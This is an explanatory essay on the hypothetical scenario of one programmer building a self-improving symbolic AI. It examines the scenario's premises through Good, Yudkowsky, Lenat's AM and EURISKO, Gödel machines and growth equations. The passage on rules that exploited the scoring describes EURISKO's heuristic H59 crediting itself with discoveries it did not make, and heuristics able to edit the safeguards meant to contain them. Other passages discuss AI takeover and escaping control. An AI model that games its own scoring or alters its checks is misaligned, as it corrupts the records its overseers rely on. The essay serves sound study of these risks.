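# A lone programmer building a self-improving AI from symbolic techniques: the autonomous, tool-like and hybrid forms of the scenario

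## The scenario, its terms and where it came from

The lone-programmer scenario is a hypothesis about how an AI more capable than any human might arise. One person, without a laboratory, staff or a large computing budget, writes a program by hand out of explicit rules and search procedures. The program looks harmless, perhaps even dull, but it can change its own code, and the changes make it better at finding further changes, until it is more capable than the person who wrote it. The software may then act on its own, remain a tool that its operator directs, or share control with the operator in proportions that shift over time.

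Large companies build today's strongest AI systems by training neural networks, which means adjusting enormous numbers of numerical settings to fit huge quantities of data. This takes hardware that no ordinary individual could pay for. The lone programmer in this scenario uses symbolic techniques instead, and no known system has fully achieved what the scenario describes.

No single author seems to have set out the whole scenario. Its parts come from several people over about five decades, and some of them would have disputed the parts that others contributed.

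### Six premises and three cases

The argument behind the scenario breaks into six premises.

1. Symbolic techniques suffice for general ability. A program made of human-written symbols, rules and search could handle the range of problems that people handle.
2. The program can improve itself. It can change its own code in ways that raise its ability.
3. The gains compound. Each improvement helps the program to find the next one, and the process does not peter out early.
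4. One person can do this before a large organisation does.
5. The result looks harmless until it exceeds its creator. Neither the author nor anyone else sees a reason to stop it in time.
6. What follows depends on who chooses the actions and whose goals they serve.

Premises 1 to 5 must all hold for the scenario to occur, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. They can also fail separately, with different results. If the gains do not compound, the programmer ends up with just a good piece of software. If a large organisation builds such a system first, the programmer's version arrives in a world that already contains stronger ones. If the program looks alarming early on, its author or somebody else may switch it off.

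Premise 6 divides the outcomes into autonomous, tool and hybrid cases. At the start, the creator, who writes the system, and the operator, who runs it, are the same person. In the autonomous case, the software chooses and carries out actions without waiting for the operator's approval. In the tool case, it produces answers, plans or code, and the operator decides what to do with them. The hybrid case covers any arrangement in which the person and the software share the choice of goals or actions.

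Whose goals the system serves is a separate question. A system aligned with its creator pursues what the creator wants, which may be bad for everyone else. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list this possibility separately, as an AI aligned with a malevolent human organisation. They sort catastrophes partly by whether the agency lies with people, with the AI, or in the relation between them, because this shows where to aim prevention. They add that a supposed tool could develop some agency of its own, so a system may move from one category to another after its author has stopped thinking about where its agency lies.

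### Symbolic AI and trained networks

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI" for symbolic AI in a 1985 book, when the approach had dominated the field for roughly a quarter of a century and had begun to lose ground. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland traced the approach to the idea that intelligence has two essential components: a lot of factual knowledge about the world, and a flexible ability to reason from it to conclusions and decisions. Computers turned this idea into a research programme because they can manipulate symbols of any kind, provided that someone specifies the symbol structures, the operations on them and when to perform each operation.

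The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1975) made the idea precise in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* by defining a physical symbol system. This is a machine with a changing collection of expressions built from symbols, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system interprets an expression by carrying out the process it designates.

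Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" here means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. They defined "general" by the scope of human action.

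Premise 1 rests only on the claim of sufficiency, which supports the lone programmer scenario less than it may seem to. Newell and Simon put no figure on "large enough", and their definition leaves open how much organising the system would need and whether one person could do it. They also presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. Their definition gives more support to premise 2. It requires a symbol system to have expressions that designate every process it is capable of, and processes that can modify any expression in arbitrary ways, so the system can edit its own procedures. Newell and Simon noted that general-purpose computers bear a strong family resemblance to the systems they had defined.

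An example from machine translation, which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960 and Haugeland later used, shows how the symbolic approach differs from a trained network. To translate "The box was in the pen," a translator has to decide whether the pen is a fountain pen or a playpen. In a symbolic system, the programmer records the typical sizes of boxes, fountain pens and playpens, and writes a rule that a thing must be smaller than whatever contains it. The program compares the sizes and picks the playpen. Anyone can read the rule and correct it if it is wrong.

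A trained network contains no such rule in readable form, and nobody wrote one for it. Its builders run it over a lot of text, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights to reduce its errors, until the weights reflect how people use "pen" near words like "box" and "in". The network may well then pick the right sense of "pen".

The symbolic version has a problem because someone, or something, has to know that size matters here. Haugeland called this the problem of relevance. A program could work through every combination of its recorded facts about pens and boxes until one settled the question, but the number of combinations explodes. Context makes the problem worse. If "They never found the microfilm" comes before the sentence, the box may be tiny, and the pen could again be a fountain pen. AI researchers struggled with the problem for at least a generation from around 1970, and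 Haugeland judged the results "never better than dismal". He thought the neglect of perception and physical skill was an even deeper fault, and concluded that the whole paradigm was misguided.

This record is serious evidence against premise 1, but it does not refute it. Haugeland himself knew of no argument that the relevance problem is unsolvable in principle. A defender of the scenario can also reply that the lone programmer's system could begin with program code instead of sentences about boxes. In code, the symbols are already explicit, and a computer can run each change to see whether it works. This reply has force, but it mostly supports premise 2. A program that excels at code would still face the relevance problem when extending its abilities to everything else.

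### Self-improvement and the program tuner

Suppose one person writes a small program, the tuner, to speed up other programs. The author gives it a list of rewrite rules, each of which pairs a pattern in source code with a faster equivalent. For example, if a loop computes the same value on every pass, one rule moves that computation before the loop so that it runs only once. The tuner searches a program for places where a rule applies. It makes the change, runs the old and new versions on the same test inputs, and keeps the new version if the outputs match and it finishes sooner. The tuner is written in the same language as the programs it speeds up. When its author runs it on its own source file, it produces a faster tuner.

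Whether this counts as the relevant kind of self-improvement depends on distinctions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better, as when some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection. Self-improvement optimises a program or adapts it to its surroundings, usually without changing its basic algorithm. In recursive self-improvement, each version must also be better than the last at producing a successor, and the process may replace the original algorithm with a completely different one several times. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did this.

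If the new tuner applies the same list of rules in less time, it has improved itself in the ordinary sense. The improvement becomes recursive if the new tuner also finds speed-ups that the old one would have missed and can use them to build a still better tuner. Yampolskiy excludes gains from simply adding hardware, so running the tuner on a rented supercomputer would not count. Buying more memory does not make a system better at improving itself, although engineering a faster type of memory might.

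A seed AI is a modest initial program designed to become far more capable by improving itself. The entry *Seed AI* on the online forum LessWrong credits the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and specifies that the program rewrites its source code "without human intervention". Turchin and Denkenberger use the term less strictly, for the earliest stages of self-improvement, and suppose that human creators will probably assist. Yampolskiy separates direct recursive improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications, from an indirect kind in which, for example, a program and a human scientist work together. The looser usage fits the lone programmer better, because someone who reads and approves every rewrite is still building a seed AI. The strict definition would exclude the tool case and most of the hybrid case before they were examined.

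### Where the parts came from

The oldest premise is that gains compound. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in 1949 that above a critical level of complexity, the process of machines building machines could "become explosive". It also cites the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 of an "explosion" that would begin once a machine could design a better machine.

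Good's best-known version appeared in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is an early form of premise 6.

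In other respects Good's scenario was quite unlike that of a lone programmer. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn by reinforcement, much as a child does, which puts him closer to the builders of today's networks than to symbolic AI. He also expected it to be very expensive, estimating that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars at ten dollars per artificial neuron. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. In both works he raised self-improvement in the strict sense almost as an aside, suggesting that if a selfish machine refused to design its own replacement, people could let it enlarge itself instead.

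Muehlhauser describes an early fictional example of concealment, Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program spreads by breaking into computer systems, discovers how to raise its own intelligence, and then fakes its death to grow in secret. Premise 5 is milder. It requires only that the program look harmless, which it can do without hiding anything.

The writings that gave seed AI its name date from 1998 to 2000. In September 1998 Yudkowsky announced *Coding A Transhuman AI*, a long, half-finished design document with the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". Its contents list includes a section on "self-swallowing compilers". A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. The phrase seems to describe a compiler that processes its own code, which would make it similar to the tuner.

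In a companion piece, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky explained the expected growth with three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is raw computing capacity, which is roughly fixed in the short run. Efficiency is the amount of intelligence a program gets out of a given amount of power. Greater intelligence lets the program optimise its own code, which raises its efficiency and, in turn, its intelligence. If each round yields too little to sustain the next, the program has hit a bottleneck. Past what he called the Transcend Point, each round yields enough to keep the process going.

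He guessed that the main bottleneck would be the program's understanding of its own architecture. He cited the precedent of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own heuristics (rules of thumb about what is worth trying) but could not program new domains for itself. He admitted that he did not know how much computing power a seed AI would need, which matters a good deal to someone working alone. A crude one might need a hundred times the power of a human brain, or an efficient one might manage on a tenth.

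The closest early match to the scenario is a December 1998 mailing-list exchange in a thread titled *Singularity: AI Morality*. Billy Brown (1998) asked why anyone should build a seed AI at all. He proposed leaving out full self-awareness, the ability to recode itself while running, and a complete goal system. Without a complete goal system, the program would stop once it had met the single goal it started with. The result would be "a very powerful tool, rather than a sentient being". It would improve more slowly, but programmers could have it much sooner.

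Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Singularity* that these features were too central to useful intelligence to remove. Without self-watching and self-improvement, he wrote, EURISKO "would collapse in a heap". He also asked how a program that could not examine itself could document its changes well enough for a person to understand them. Neither man had a system to test, so both argued from intuitions about design, although Yudkowsky could point to EURISKO as a program that had existed.

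The next day, in his second post (1998) in *Singularity*, Brown proposed a path that starts with a very limited code-writing program, which he compared to the wizards in Microsoft Access. After a few steps it becomes a "coding domdule", a module competent in the domain of programming, which its makers sell as a programmer's tool to pay for a real research project. After several major revisions over several years, the program might be good enough to turn into a seed AI. Brown wanted to stop short of that and have people decide on each improvement, tell the program to write it, and add the code themselves.

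Brown did not expect the arrangement to last, because "eventually we'll make a sentient version without meaning to". His scenario combines a harmless product with a threshold crossed unnoticed, as in premise 5. His preferred solution was to join parts of the AI to human minds, so that "our fate doesn't end up in the hands of one individual". He did not say whether the "individual" was a person or a machine. His builder would not work alone for long, since income from the tool was supposed to fund a project.

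Yudkowsky rejected the solitary route. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he described a seed AI as "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself to increase intelligence". He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that a team working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools. He proposed open-source development instead, and an industry that would grow up around AI as an unobtrusive aid to programmers. In a note added after July 2000, he partly reversed this, saying that a private research team would design the seed AI because the job might take fewer resources than he had thought. He still had a team in mind. Whether one person could do the work remains in dispute, and premise 4 has the least precedent in earlier writing of the six premises.

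Later comparisons of AI takeover scenarios use the label "brain in a box" for cases in which a single system, in a world otherwise much like the present one, rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes control in pursuit of goals that people do not share. In slower scenarios, by contrast, many systems gain influence together as businesses and governments come to depend on them. The lone programmer's autonomous AI, if its goals are misaligned, fits the "brain in a box" label except that it is built from symbolic techniques, whereas accounts of the brain in a box usually assume a system that gets its goals from training. The tool form does not fit the label, because the person still decides what to do.

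## How a symbolic program can rewrite its own rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote two programs to make discoveries. The first, AM, appeared in 1976 and explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of rules. When AM ran out of things to find, Lenat concluded that it needed new rules, so he set out to build EURISKO, a program that could invent them. Yudkowsky cited EURISKO in 1998 as a precedent for seed AI. The two programs are the best historical evidence on premise 2, that a symbolic program can improve itself, and they also bear on premise 1.

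### Concepts, slots and an agenda

AM stored each mathematical concept as a frame, a record with named slots. The frame for "set of sets" had slots for a definition, known examples, related concepts, and Worth, a score for how useful or interesting the concept seemed. The definition was a few lines of Lisp, the programming language Lenat used to write AM. Running them on any object showed whether it was a set of sets.

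Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, put AM's starting stock at about a hundred of these frames, all very incomplete and all from elementary set theory. AM also had 243 heuristics, each of which paired a condition with an action. It used them to fill empty slots and create new frames, and it decided what to do next from an agenda. This was a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, with reasons attached to each task and a rating based on those reasons. The program repeated four steps:

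1. Take the task with the highest rating.
2. Collect the heuristics attached to the concept in question and to its generalisations.
3. Run the heuristics whose conditions hold, until the time allotted to the task runs out.
4. Store the results, which may include new concepts and new tasks for the agenda.

AM usually created a concept by editing the Lisp code of an old one. For example, the definition of "set of sets" checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in that code, it got a test for lists whose members are all lists. AM then treated the new test as defining a worthwhile concept, gave the concept a frame, and might later search for examples of it.

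Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both of Lenat's programs at MIT, explained in *Discovery Systems* (1987) how a few such steps led AM to the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. If some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic defined a new concept for the overlap. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, made a concept of those, and looked at which numbers factored that way, which gave it the primes. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM applied it to addition and the primes, compared the sums with the even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

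Lenat reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that every whole number above one factorises uniquely into primes. According to white-flame, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the machine had only 256k of main memory, and the Lisp system took up more than half of it.

### Why AM stalled

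As AM built concepts out of other concepts, its new definitions grew from two lines to half a page, and the editing operations that had worked well on short definitions now mostly produced rubbish. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the second program, traces both the early success and the later failure to the same cause. Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts are very short Lisp programs. A small change to one of these programs therefore had a good chance of producing another useful concept, even though AM made the change without regard to the program's meaning. Lenat admitted that this explanation made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

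In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown (a different Brown from the one in the 1998 mailing-list exchange) took this explanation further. They gave representation a crucial and unique role in forming theories, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in a concept that an AI program discovers. Some of the meaning resides in the reader, as it does with AM's "numbers".

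AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, and had derived from it a looser test for whether they were the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE used the two tests to search for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. It found that replacing every element with the same token, T, did this, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat saw that these lists behaved like the natural numbers and named them "Numbers", but AM represented them only as a special kind of list with some interesting properties.

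Haase thought this step also helped explain why AM ran down. CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of relationships, those produced by trivial changes to lists, such as adding or reordering elements. Once it had reduced everything to rows of identical tokens, it had no structure left to work on, and AM never used it again. Haase concluded that a discovery program gets stuck unless it produces concepts that it can use to form new ones.

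Haase's explanation is compatible with Lenat's but suggests a different repair. If the problem is long definitions, as in Lenat's explanation, the program needs a better vocabulary that makes them short again. Haase's explanation is dead-end concepts, and a better vocabulary will not help with those unless every new concept is also fit for further use. For this reason, Haase's own program, Cyrano, expressed all its concepts in a single uniform language, but it was still under development in 1987.

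Other researchers doubted that anyone could say why AM worked. In *AM* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna used the program as a case study of a wider fault in AI research, where people built large, impressive-looking programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Their critique appeared in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as Lenat and Brown's article. Three years later, Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish what caused its successes and failures. This is a little hard on Lenat and Haase, who both went back to AM. But their explanations came from hindsight, and neither measured how much of AM's output depended on any particular heuristic or on Lenat's reading of the results.

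### Rules in the same format as everything else

Lenat first planned to improve on AM by making heuristics another subject for the program to explore, alongside sets and numbers, and applying the existing heuristics to each other. "Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat wrote. Each heuristic had two working slots, IF and THEN, and some slots held more than a page of Lisp code, which almost any blind change would break.

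He solved this by breaking the heuristics into smaller pieces. In EURISKO a heuristic had dozens of possible slots, including one for a quick test of possible relevance, another for a slower and stricter test, and others for making conjectures, defining new concepts and printing results. The average slot shrank from 60 lines of code to three, and the old editing operations then produced a high proportion of working heuristics again. EURISKO could also define new kinds of slot, and on average it added one for every seven heuristics it found.

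This put heuristics in the same format as every other concept. A heuristic that generalised concepts could therefore also generalise heuristics, so EURISKO needed no special class of rules for changing rules.

An invented example, using the program tuner from the previous section, shows how this works. Suppose that its author stores the rewrite rules as frames, and adds a rule for changing other rules:

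| Slot | Hoist | Widen |
|---|---|---|
| If | A calculation is inside a loop; its inputs stay the same on every pass; the loop runs more than 100 times | A rule has succeeded in over 90% of its trials |
| Then | Move the calculation in front of the loop | Copy the rule and delete one of its conditions |
| Creator | The author | The author |
| Record | 38 successes in 40 trials | None yet |
| Worth | 500 | 500 |

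A new rule starts with a Worth of 400. It gains 5 points each time the tuner keeps a change it proposed and loses 10 each time the tuner rejects one. The rule in its Creator slot gains or loses a tenth as much.

Hoist has succeeded in 95% of its trials, so Widen applies to it. Widen makes a copy, Hoist-B, without the condition that the loop must run more than 100 times. The tuner tries Hoist-B on 60 loops. It keeps 54 of the changes and rejects the other 6, which were in short loops and produced no measurable saving. Hoist-B gains 270 points and loses 60, which takes it to 610. Widen gets a tenth of the net gain and rises to 521.

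Widen then makes another copy, Hoist-C, without the condition that the inputs must stay the same. Moving a calculation whose inputs change usually alters the program's output, so when the tuner tries Hoist-C 40 times, it rejects 38 of the changes. Hoist-C falls from 400 to 30, and the tuner deletes it. Widen drops to 484, slightly below where it began. The two changes the tuner kept are probably bugs that its test inputs failed to expose.

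Widen is also a frame, so another rule could edit it, perhaps by adding a condition that protects any test of whether inputs change. The tuner would then be better at editing its own rules.

Something similar happened in EURISKO. A heuristic called H12 had a good record, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. EURISKO changed an AND to an OR in H12's quick test for relevance. The new version passed the test much more often but was actually relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. EURISKO gave the new heuristics only a limited chance of being followed, recorded how they performed, and eventually made the AND/OR rule permanent, along with a variant of another.

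In a 1982 paper, Lenat had called heuristics "compiled hindsight", which describes the episode well. The episode was also a small step of recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, because the change made EURISKO better at making further changes, but one such step falls far short of sustained self-improvement.

### Fleets, circuits and mathematics

EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each entrant designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He typed in 146 frames describing weapons, armour, damage and so on, and a reasonable starting fleet. EURISKO ran simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each. After every battle it compared the two fleets, proposed several general rules that could explain why one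 had won, and checked them against past battles. If more than one rule passed, it designed new fleets to test those rules against each other.

The scores changed as the battles went on. EURISKO found that ships could carry enough armour to make energy guns useless against them, and the energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*.

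Most human entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of which were the same slow, heavily armoured type with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy sank about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited, but it won again in 1982 with a fleet of very fast ships that had no armour.

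These wins depended on loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real naval design. He thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, because the program had few built-in assumptions about what a fleet should look like.

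EURISKO also relied on Lenat's help. It ran for 1,300 hours, mostly overnight, and Lenat went through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding the ones he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, adding that "neither party could have won alone". By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

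That estimate is one participant's impression. But if the human share was anywhere near 60%, the Traveller wins are evidence about a person and a program improving the program together, which Yampolskiy would class as indirect improvement. They are much weaker evidence that EURISKO could have kept improving without Lenat.

It is also unclear how much the self-editing contributed. Lenat argued that there were too many possible fleets for systematic or random search, since each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 different designs. But a simple hill-climbing program, which makes small changes to a fleet and keeps those that win, can also work with that many possibilities. Running one on the same simulator for the same 1,300 hours would have been a fairer test.

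Lenat's work on simulated evolution comes closer to a proper comparison. The simulated animals made almost no progress when they mutated at random, but they progressed rapidly when EURISKO's heuristics guided the mutations, for instance by changing two traits together if those traits had improved together before. This is good evidence that learned rules can beat random mutation, though only in a simulation that Lenat had written.

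EURISKO's work on three-dimensional computer chips took about ten times as long as its work on the fleets. The program put together regions of material, worked out what the resulting device would do, and judged whether it was useful. It quickly rediscovered well-known components, including a standard type of transistor, because these were short expressions in the language Lenat had given it. His expert adviser, James Gibbons of Stanford, then decided that they were working at too low a level, so they moved to a more abstract one. There, heuristics that favoured symmetry produced a simple device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. Lenat's group made it the basic building block of its chip designs. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

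The results in mathematics were more modest. EURISKO started with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered a thousand more over roughly 500 hours. It rated 200 of these as interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that great minds had already exhausted the field, or that he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

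### Rules that exploited the scoring

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not at first understand why it was so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing itself.

The invented tuner has the same weakness. Widen earns points when its name is in the Creator slot of a successful rule, so a version that wrote its name into every successful rule would score very highly. The program doesn't need to understand cheating or want anything for this to happen. EURISKO generated many variants and favoured those with high scores, and changing the records was an easy way to score highly.

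Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not change, which made EURISKO less able to modify itself. He was fortunate that H59's score of 999 was so conspicuous, since a rule that falsely credited itself with one discovery in twenty might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

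During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics, and one of the first it deleted was itself.

### The recovered source code

For four decades, outsiders could not check most of this because Lenat kept EURISKO's source code private. In his last decades, he said that he no longer had a copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer found AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller in a public archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computer. White_Flame explained in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files while Lenat was alive.

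Another programmer then ran EURISKO on a modern revival of its original Lisp system "with almost no changes". seveno4 has published the code with instructions in *EURISKO*, so anyone can try it. This shows that EURISKO was a real, working program whose rules can be inspected, but it does not confirm Lenat's claims about them. To confirm those claims, someone would have to repeat the fleet or circuit runs, preferably once with a person removing bad heuristics each morning and once without.

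### Proof and experience as grounds for change

EURISKO accepted a new rule provisionally and let its later performance decide its fate. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter standard in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a program that runs some initial strategy for dealing with its environment while also searching for proofs about its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software, what it knows of the environment, and a utility function, which is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that

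U(switch to the new code now) > U(keep the current code and go on searching)

where U is the expected utility. The right-hand side makes this more demanding than it looks. Suppose that the current code would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed, and a proposed rewrite would earn 105. If continuing the search can be expected to lead to a rewrite worth 110, after allowing for the time it takes, the condition fails and the machine keeps looking. Schmidhuber could therefore show that any rewrite the machine does make is optimal, given its axioms and its utility function.

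The guarantee has limits. The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some good rewrites may be unprovable. The proof is also only as reliable as the axioms. Requiring a proof might not have stopped H59 either. If the utility function rewards a high score in the records, and the machine can change the records, it may be able to prove that changing them is useful. In some recent systems, foundation models edit their own code but use tests instead of proofs.

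The Gödel machine is attractive to a lone programmer because its core is short enough for one person to write. The difficulty is in the proofs. It is much harder to prove that a new way of planning will earn more reward in a world that the axioms describe only roughly than to prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as a slower one.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, describes AERA, a system that starts from a small seed of knowledge and goals and learns from experience. It stores what it learns as many small models, each linking one pattern of events to another that should follow. AERA can run a model forwards to make a prediction, or backwards from a goal to find a possible step towards it. It tracks how often each model is right, discards those that fail too often, and builds new ones when something unexpected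 happens. It can also model its own operation, and a scheduler gives the most computing time to whatever reasoning seems most valuable at that moment.

An AERA prototype learned to take part in a real-time spoken interview, including gestures, by watching people do it. This task is messier than a board game, and nobody wrote the rules of conversation into the program. The improvement is "bounded" because it stays within limits of knowledge, time and resources, and within constraints set by the designers. AERA changes its models but not the underlying system that runs them. This makes it safer to leave running than EURISKO was, but further from a seed AI that can replace its own basic algorithm.

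### How far premises 1 and 2 hold up

Premise 2 holds in a limited form. EURISKO changed its own heuristics, and some of the changes made it better at its work. It did far worse at changing the rest of its code. Lenat had represented EURISKO's main control loop as a set of frames so that the program could improve it, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

Lenat also gave EURISKO frames for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of the functions in its own code. EURISKO found that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are the same object in memory, is a special case of EQUAL, a slower test of whether they have the same contents. It then went through its code replacing one with the other. A few changes were improvements, but most replacements of EQUAL with EQ were, in Lenat's words, "downright bugs". He compared a large program to thousands of parts in an unstable equilibrium, where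 a random change is likely to cause an error. The changes worked only in functions that he had already divided into small slots with known purposes.

Testing every change, as the tuner does, limits the harm from bad ones as long as the tests are good, and computing time is far cheaper now than in 1983. But testing only filters candidates without making good ones more common, and both of Lenat's programs struggled when good candidates became rare.

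The evidence for premise 1 is weaker. EURISKO worked in eight domains, impressive for its time, but a person had to prepare each of them. Lenat concluded that in a suitable domain the program must be able to simulate or carry out experiments inside the computer, and that it cannot get beyond what its simulator contains. With a simulator based on Newton's physics, he wrote, it might arrive at Newton's laws but not at Einstein's. In domains without a deep model, such as the psychology of its own users, EURISKO learned very little. It played Go, but never very well.

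The problem of relevance, which had held back symbolic AI elsewhere, also did not arise in the Traveller tournament. Everything that could affect a battle was in the rulebook, and Lenat had decided which parts of it to encode. He seems to have concluded that a program outside such a game needs an enormous amount of background knowledge. He spent much of the rest of his career on Cyc, a vast hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. According to White_Flame, he originally intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant for EURISKO.

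## Whether the improvements compound

EURISKO got better at editing its own rules at least once, which supports premise 2, but it later slowed down, and premise 3 requires the gains to compound. A program can keep improving for years without improving any faster. People who discuss self-improving AI often treat three claims as one: that a program improves itself once, that it keeps improving itself, and that each gain makes the next one come sooner.

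Yampolskiy gives an example of self-improvement that soon stops. A supercompiler, much like the tuner, is a program that rewrites source code to make it run faster. Applied to its own source code, it might produce a version that is 20% faster. That version, applied to itself, might add another 3%. After a few more rounds the gains would fall to zero, leaving the supercompiler about a quarter faster than when it began.

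### A growth model

A simple equation separates the claims:

dI/dt = kI^r

Here I is the system's capability, t is time in years, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r measures how strongly current capability affects the speed of further improvement. If r is 0, the system gains the same amount every year, however capable it is. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast.

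Suppose that I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so that capability at first grows by 10% a year whatever the value of r. When r is 1, the solution is I = e^(kt). Otherwise it is

I = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

With r = 0.5, the bracket after 20 years is 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the outer exponent is 2, so I is 4. With r = 1, I is e², or about 7.4. With r = 1.5, the bracket is 1 − 0.05t and the outer exponent is −2. The bracket reaches zero at 20 years, so I grows without limit as t approaches 20.

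| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

With r = 1, capability doubles every 6.9 years. With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second 11.7. With r = 1.5, the first three take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years, and later ones shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 20 years. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the equation must stop applying before then because of some limit it leaves out.

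"Each gain speeds the next" is therefore ambiguous. With r = 0.5, the system adds 0.56 in the first five years and 0.94 in the last five, so it speeds up in absolute terms, but its percentage growth keeps falling. An explosion in the mathematical sense needs r above 1.

The lone-programmer scenario requires less than this. If r is 0.5 but k is 10 per year, capability reaches 36 after one year. A program whose percentage growth is falling could still far surpass its author if it started fast enough. Premise 3 requires the gains to last until the program has passed its author, which depends on k and the starting point as well as on r.

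After five years the three cases in the table stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and someone watching such a program could not tell them apart, because any realistic measurement of capability would be too rough.

### What r depends on

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so it is high when a lot of good work produces little gain.

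If optimisation power grows with capability as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, the ratio becomes the growth equation, with r = a − b. If the system does all the work on itself, and doubling its capability doubles the work it can do, a is 1. If doubling its capability also makes each further gain about 1.4 times as hard to find, b is 0.5, and so is r. With a still at 1, r would reach 1.5 if each doubling made further gains about 30% easier to find.

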